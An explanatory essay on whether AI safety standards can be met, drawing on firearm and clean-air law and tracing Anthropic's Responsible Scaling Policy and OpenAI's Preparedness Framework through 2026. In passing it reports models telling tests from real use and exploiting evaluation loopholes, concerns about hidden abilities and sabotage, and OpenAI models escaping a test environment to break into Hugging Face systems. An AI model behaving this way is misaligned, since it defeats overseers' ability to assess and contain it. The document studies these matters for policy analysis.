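# Designing AI safety standards that real systems can satisfy

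## What makes a safety standard possible to satisfy

A safety standard sets a condition that a manufacturer, operator or software developer must meet before putting something into use, and occasionally nobody can meet it. From 2013, California required every new semiautomatic pistol model to stamp microscopic identifying characters onto the cartridge cases it fired. No manufacturer in the world made such a pistol, and over the next ten years no new model joined the state's list of handguns approved for sale, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law Requiring Certain Safety Features for Handguns* (2023).

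The same law already made two demands that manufacturers could meet. Since 2007, new pistols had needed a device that shows whether the gun is loaded and a mechanism that blocks firing when the magazine is not fully inserted. Thirty-two semiautomatic pistols were added to the list under those conditions before the stamping rule took effect. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar mix of demands they can meet and demands they can't. Since 2023, several of them have published safety rules for their own most capable models, and governments have begun to write related requirements into law. Some of these conditions require things that no current system can do, or that no one can show a system does.

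A standard is achievable if at least one real system can meet it, someone can show that it does, and someone is willing to spend the money and effort both require. An aspirational standard is based on what would be safe enough, or ideal, whether or not any system can meet it yet. It may turn out to be achievable, but the way its drafters arrived at it doesn't make that likely.

### Four ways to be out of reach

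The simplest obstacle to satisfying a standard is that no existing system performs well enough. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives an example from computer security in its announcement of the third version of its safety policy. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's "SL5" security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Such an assessment applies only to the time it was made, and engineers sometimes find a way to meet the standard later.

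A system can also be good enough without anyone being able to prove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why this is so common in AI safety. A researcher can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to succeed in a test. To show that a model will not do something, the researcher has to allow for hostile users, unfamiliar conditions and behaviour that the test never provoked, and has to put a limit on the worst case, whereas ordinary AI research reports an average. A test that finds no faults is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey with over 100 contributors, that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

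Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out. Making the model safer would not help much here, because the company lacks a good way to measure the risk.

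A standard may also be too expensive to satisfy, but this is hard to judge because the party that knows the costs is usually the party that wants the rule relaxed. In the 1970s an electricity company serving St. Louis claimed that it could not obey Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide and stay in business. It alleged that the available removal equipment would cost more than $500 million to install and over $120 million a year to carry and run, and that no reliable equipment existed. The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976, as printed in the Environmental Law Reporter). The Court observed in a footnote that in a literal sense no pollution plan is infeasible, since a plant can always comply by shutting down. It held that the statute did not allow the company's argument at that stage, so it never tested the figures.

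Finally, a company may be able to afford to meet a standard only if its competitors have to meet it too. Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its policy in 2026, and it writes in the revised version that it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". One proposed remedy is an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its own commitment. The discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, includes sample wording from his earlier writing that would let a developer stop complying if someone outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. A law that bound every competitor would remove the need for such a clause, but it would not make SL5 security possible or the biological tests conclusive.

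### Where the level comes from

Whether a standard can be met depends a good deal on how its drafters chose the level. A risk-based standard sets its limit by how much harm is acceptable, regardless of what is feasible. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 took this approach to the main air pollutants. They required limits strict enough to protect public health and gave states three years to meet them. Such a limit may be easy or impossible to meet, and drafters can't know which from the method alone.

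A technology-based standard bases its limit on what available or best-performing equipment achieves. For example, a rule might require every power station to emit no more than the cleanest one now running. At least one plant can meet such a rule from the first day, though the remaining harm may still be large. Congress knew the difference and expressly allowed regulators, in other sections of the same act, to weigh the state of technology and the cost of compliance.

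A standard can also deliberately set a limit beyond present technology, with a deadline, to make industry invent. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing standard. In *Union Electric*, the Court described the 1970 amendments this way, saying they were designed to make polluters develop devices that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible". The air limits were thus technology-forcing in effect, although their levels were based on health risk.

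Other rules compare the new thing with something people already accept. For example, a self-driving car may be required to crash no more often than a human driver. In AI, the comparison is often with other models. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies state their tolerance as marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Companies can usually meet such a standard, provided someone can measure both the new model's risk and the baseline. But the baseline changes as new models are released. If competitors have already released dangerous models, one more adds little risk, so each company can meet the standard while the total risk climbs.

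A process-based standard prescribes steps instead of results. Under the chipmaker Nvidia's framework, a model with the highest risk score needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Nearly any organisation can comply with such a rule, but how much it improves safety depends on which models the committee is willing to reject.

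### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

Nvidia's document is a frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on the protections those models need. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Most of these policies focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models acting autonomously.

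Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model. Under a typical rule, a developer whose model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon must add tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. Such a rule can fail if the developer cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, or knows that it has but cannot supply the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone create a biological weapon, so each applied the stronger protections as a precaution.

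A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers borrowed the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists sample claims that might support such an argument, including the claim that a system cannot connect to external databases or the internet. An engineer can check this claim by inspecting how the system is built. Other claims on the list rely on the model refusing to do certain things or being assumed unable to do them, which again raises the problem of proving an absence.

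Bare thresholds and safety cases place the burden of proof differently. Under a bare threshold, work continues until someone shows that the model is dangerous, even if the tests are too weak to reveal the danger. If a developer must instead present a safety case before going ahead, weak tests stop the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do), acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those available when it was written. Requiring one could therefore halt work on such models, even if the drafters did not intend this.

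### What happens when nobody can comply

A de facto ban is a rule that permits an activity in words but that nothing can satisfy, so the activity stops. California's stamping rule worked this way for a decade, but only for new handgun models. In a 2023 case, a federal judge described the state's pistol requirements as "an outright prohibition on commercial sales of a wide segment of modern arms". Older models stayed on the state's list without the new features, and by 2023 every handgun on it was there under that exemption.

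A ban that no one enforces is likely to be neglected. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. A binding law can also be neglected if its penalty seems too drastic to impose. In a concurring opinion in *Union Electric*, Justice Lewis Powell supposed that officials would find some basis for keeping the St. Louis power stations running despite the violation.

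Another problem is paper compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule, or reporting that one has met it, without adopting the practice it was meant to produce. The 2025 *Update* describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. The wording of a rule can make this easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to halt work because it requires the developer only to specify its safeguards, not to prove them sufficient.

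Gaming the test is similar, except that the system does pass, without having the quality the test was supposed to detect. With AI, this can happen without the company planning it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

The pistol rule has led to revision and perhaps to invention, the two remaining outcomes. In September 2023 California replaced the original mandate with a conditional one, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. From January 2028, newly made semiautomatic pistols sold by dealers must have stamping parts, but only if the department has first found that the technology works and that buyers can readily get it. In July 2025 the department found that an engraved firing pin can mark a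 cartridge case, which met the first condition. It must decide on availability by July 2027, and the law also provides for state grants or contracts to bring the parts to market. These developments don't prove that the original rule was achievable, because the version the state defended in court in 2018 required stamping in two places.

The federal litigation, not the new law, reopened the list. A judge in that litigation had suspended the old requirements in March 2023. The state added 25 new models on 3 September 2026, according to *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), a notice from CRPA, which campaigned against the rule.

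### The dispute over impossible rules

In the 2018 case, the gun industry's trade association relied on an old maxim in California's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. An appeal court agreed that judges could strike down the stamping rule if compliance proved impossible, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to Justia's summary of *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State*, the maxim helps judges interpret a statute and sometimes find an exception in it, but doesn't give them the power to cancel it. In a passage that Government Technology quotes, Justice Goodwin Liu allowed that impossibility can occasionally excuse a particular violation. It was not the court's role to decide whether a legislature is wise to write such rules.

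One view is that an unachievable rule protects nobody. Powell found it hard to believe that Congress would have kept its position if it had foreseen the St. Louis case, since cutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than dirty air would. John Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* argues that very strict standards are one reason regulators control too few hazards. Karnofsky similarly argues that "overreaching" on AI can do harm without the political will to treat it like nuclear power. The pistol rule gives this view some support, since for ten years it kept newer designs off the market while older ones without the stamping feature stayed on sale.

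The opposing view is that a dangerous product should be kept off the market until it can meet the rule. The Senate committee behind the 1970 amendments wrote that public health mattered more than technical feasibility, and that existing polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down". Environmental law professors took the same position in the California case, arguing in a brief quoted in Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018) that what defines technology forcing is requiring better technology than the market offers. If companies could defeat a rule by claiming it was impossible to meet, those best placed to solve the problem would gain by leaving it unsolved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* applies the argument to AI. It proposes that its project strictly follow a standard requiring the builders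 to show that the risk is acceptably low, though it grants that conclusive proof may be unavailable before they train the model. A critic replying to Karnofsky added that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on what happens during the wait. St. Louis already relied on the power stations that the law might have closed, whereas Californians could keep buying older pistols. When a company holds back an AI model, the public misses out on new benefits, and it avoids the danger only if no competitor releases something similar in the meantime.

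## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and has explained in unusual detail which of its targets it met and which it gave up. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the company itself, and much of it comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest revision and had argued for it inside Anthropic for about a year.

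### The 2023 design

The first policy consisted of if-then commitments that tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more about the right safeguards once models at those levels were closer.

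In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The safety levels had force because Anthropic would have to stop if it could not build the safeguards in time.

At first, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, as Williams and Freund describe it, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had developed the idea of such policies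 in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. Its suggested escape clause would also have required a developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Because of the footnote, all of Anthropic's commitments were technically conditional, but many people thought the pause was a firm promise.

The required safeguards were risk-based. Karnofsky writes that they came from abstract views about what would make each risk small, not from judgments about what was achievable. He had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and that some hard goals might become achievable later. A few looked unachievable even then, notably protecting model weights from governments if powerful AI arrived very soon. He thought it was still worth agreeing that these goals were desirable and working out the rest later. He did not expect people to treat the goals as promises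 that the company could hardly ever change.

Under the policy, Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would stay under the threshold through considerable further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It switched to informal estimates in version 2.0. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one rushed its teams and made the tests worse.

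### Three targets and how they fared

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. One half of that standard covers misuse, and it required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak, or trick into giving help that the developer has blocked. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

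Making the classifiers work in a commercial product took much more than research. Engineers had to fit them into live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, or decided who should be exempt. Partners that offer the models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without a policy that made it a declared company goal.

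We can't compare Anthropic's record with what it would have done without the policy. Some other companies have built similar classifiers, which may mean that they followed Anthropic's example or that the industry would have built them anyway. Karnofsky himself isn't sure that the result was worth the effort. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier protection that it had not noticed earlier, and raised its risk rating, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic had probably been describing the standard as met while part of the protection was missing.

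The other half of ASL-3 covers security, mainly against theft of the model weights, and staff disagreed about what it required. Some believed that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others believed that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic probably met the standard under this second interpretation even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

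Anthropic wrote the easier reading into the policy in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people with unguarded access to a model, which is likelier to come from a jailbreak that works on everything than from theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights in any case. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it was due to meet it, so it will have trouble convincing anyone that the deadline played no part.

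Karnofsky thinks the security work built up the company's capacity, but he worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

The goals beyond ASL-3 were far from achievable. Anthropic had never written them out fully, but staff generally took them to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps making the models equally resistant to jailbreaks by those hackers. The RAND report on model weights ranks security levels by the attackers they would stop, and SL4 would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. RAND considers SL5 impossible at present and thinks reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible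 way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

According to Karnofsky, these goals did little to motivate people, and preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

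Karnofsky concludes from the three cases that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner who tries for a personal record will run faster than one who tries for the world record. This advice is hard to apply because nobody knew in 2023 which targets were achievable. Karnofsky says only that the jailbreak goal "turned out" to be achievable. If the 2023 drafters had included only goals they were confident of reaching, they might have left it out.

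### The cost of admitting danger

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls. His account should be read with caution because he was arguing for a change he had led, but employees don't often volunteer that their company's incentives were distorting its safety assessments.

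Events in February 2026 fit his description. The AI R&D-4 threshold covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

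A second problem was that the evidence was inconclusive. On biological weapons, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, a position Karnofsky calls a "grey zone". The company was still in that position more than nine months after activating ASL-3, despite an expensive randomised trial.

At ASL-3 this was tolerable because the company could apply the safeguards on suspicion at a reasonable cost. At ASL-4 the same suspicion would have stopped its work. The 2023 plan also relied on Anthropic using evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. But a company in the grey zone has little such evidence, and Karnofsky expects that others would see a lone pause as a false alarm. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince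 everyone else.

### Version 3.0

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 split the old requirements into two parts. One part is now advice to the whole industry that, at each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For models that can automate research, making that argument would probably require security at about RAND's SL4 and controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. Anthropic commits to promoting these recommendations but does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

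The other part sets out the fairly modest commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do. The company will keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. If a model might be able to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For models that can automate research, it will pursue the goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

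The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. When staff wrote the Roadmap, they asked who would have to take part in each piece of work and whether those people thought it was doable. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to cover some models that only employees use, and it gives an overall estimate of risk, even if it is high. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

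Anthropic dropped the general promise to keep risk below an acceptable level or stop. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and changed SL4 security from its own future commitment to a recommendation. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which the old version had only kept under assessment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain these removals.

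Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument for safety, in which case Anthropic must at least match them. Previously, Anthropic could be excused from its safeguards only if a rival was careless, but now it has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it may carry on.

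### Objections and replies

Critics questioned the value of a commitment that a company can revise just as it starts to constrain the company. Anthropic promises to make a good argument about releasing models, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases.

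People had also relied on the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy was binding. When he and others predicted that Anthropic would change it under pressure, they were often dismissed or insulted. Habryka accepts that the text always allowed revision, but he still considers the change a broken promise. Karnofsky concedes part of this, writing that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

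Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, could follow this change too and weaken their promises without adding any new transparency. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because Anthropic would have had to make a sacrifice to give it. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect.

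Some critics disputed that Anthropic had to accept the political climate as it was. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped to make a pause seem unthinkable, and that the company should be saying loudly that incentives were forcing it to give up things humanity needs. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this argument, saying that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases highly capable models.

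They nevertheless sided with Anthropic, though their initial reaction was "rather negative". They think the company had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind and, in its own view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause later, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

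The temptation they see in the second option remains, however. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that others already pose. It must then explain the comparison publicly and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. That is more scrutiny than the old footnote provided, but the company still benefits from finding that the added risk is small.

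On competition, Karnofsky replies that the critics misjudge the other companies. An executive had told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky goes further, believing that some firms close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Regulators may learn from the revision that companies will not carry out the strictest measures alone, and he thinks they should know this because it is true.

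He decided against keeping the old text until the company needed the escape clause, because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from and a last-minute change would have looked worse. He also denies that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that this revision took a year of effort. That shows the process is slow, but it doesn't address Habryka's complaint that employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding.

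### Results since February 2026

Some of Anthropic's new targets have now come due. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the wording of each past goal, so readers can compare it with the outcome Anthropic reports.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic chose not to set a follow-up goal |
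| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by its Advanced AI Framework |
| First phase of a mock research environment under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built, and runs on live systems |
| Red-teaming that beats the company's bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
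| Systematic checks that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |

The red-teaming goal is the most convincing success because it came with a test that Anthropic could have failed. The company's automated system took on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers as participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. This shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses in its classifiers, but it doesn't show whether the company has fixed them.

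The retired goal concerned the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave. The company kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but did less than planned to challenge its own arguments that the models are safe. It also dropped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic removed the goal from the list eighteen days after its target date and says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective.

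The mock research environment complicates Karnofsky's argument. In May Anthropic postponed the project and doubted that networks isolated from the internet were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had called this work a moonshot and warned that it might drop it. Evidently, a goal that looks out of reach can still produce something useful if the first step is small and failure doesn't force anyone to stop work. Two of the larger goals remain open. Anthropic aims to have records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats by January 2027, and to finish a broad security overhaul by July 2027.

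Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used this power for the August report, though METR did examine the section on automated research.

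Much of the 186-page August report has to argue that particular problems are absent. In its case against sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals wherever it works, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

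The threshold for automated research has caused most of the trouble with definitions. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress. The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve far less, because more research effort does not translate directly into faster progress.

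Version 3.4, from July 2026, changed the definition again to exclude cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The threshold is also met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

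On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its rate of progress and on the models it expected to build (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's research as a whole, not a single model.

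The old policy had a very similar threshold, AI R&D-5, and on Karnofsky's account crossing it would have forced a pause or slowdown. Under the new policy Anthropic could declare the threshold met and keep working, which gives some support to his claim that companies assess risk more honestly when the answer has milder consequences for them. Anthropic may still have been slow to declare it. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low.

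The declaration also came before the Roadmap was complete. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had called this level of automation plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have finished most of the listed goals by then. The monitoring project and the security overhaul were still unfinished in October. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

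On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is to last six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues that companies need to slow down.

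Anthropic held the model back from customers for six weeks, although critics of version 3.0 had feared that it would hold nothing back without the old promise. But the delay applies only to release, and a model can automate research inside the company without being released. The delay therefore does not disprove Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading developer would slow its development significantly because of a policy like this one.

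## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI slowed the training of its most advanced models in the summer of 2026, partly because of its own safety policy. In early August, it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in that policy. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. The published policy contained none for that level, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the finding.

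### Two versions of the rule

Under the first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff were to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were to score each model before and after adding protections, which OpenAI called mitigations. The company could release a model only if the second score was medium or lower. The limit for further development was one level higher, so only "models with a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below can be developed further".

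The rule also applied to forecasts. In a worked example, staff discover a better way of prompting and predict that a new model will pose a critical cyber risk within six months. The company stops training it until protections can keep the risk at the high level, and an outside auditor checks those protections before the model reaches the critical level. Research that makes the model safer can continue. OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

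This rule was demanding because OpenAI had to obtain a lower score, not just describe its precautions. It planned to get the second score by giving the protected model the same tests of dangerous abilities. That method suits a model that refuses to help with hacking, but not one that engineers have isolated, because isolation limits the damage a model can do but doesn't lower its test score. In 2025 OpenAI called the method "flawed" and dropped it.

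The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, it must have such safeguards during development too. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security.

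Read literally, the framework would allow OpenAI to end the halt by writing a standard, though OpenAI would still need adequate safeguards to continue. The framework's examples of safeguards are all for High models. OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels undefined for a similar reason.

OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In 2023, to qualify, a model had to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. From 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The consequences of reaching the Critical level also became less definite.

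Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if the company had taken appropriate precautions. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium, but that limit also applied after precautions, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The larger change was replacing a test score with the company's judgement. When OpenAI announced the new version, it said its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, would review reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advise top management on whether the model was safe enough to release.

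### From the first warning to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident led to a slowdown that the Critical finding then prolonged.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| July | Begins a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident |
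| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Still has its largest planned training run on hold; promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Pauses training again; publishes guidelines on safety cases |

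OpenAI had much less warning than the six months imagined in the 2023 example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model weights. Some of this work had already begun. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff had told a security conference earlier that week that testing was slowing during security upgrades.

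OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, and engineers then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. Astra had to meet the tightest security rules, and a "significant number" of its training and testing workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. It wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

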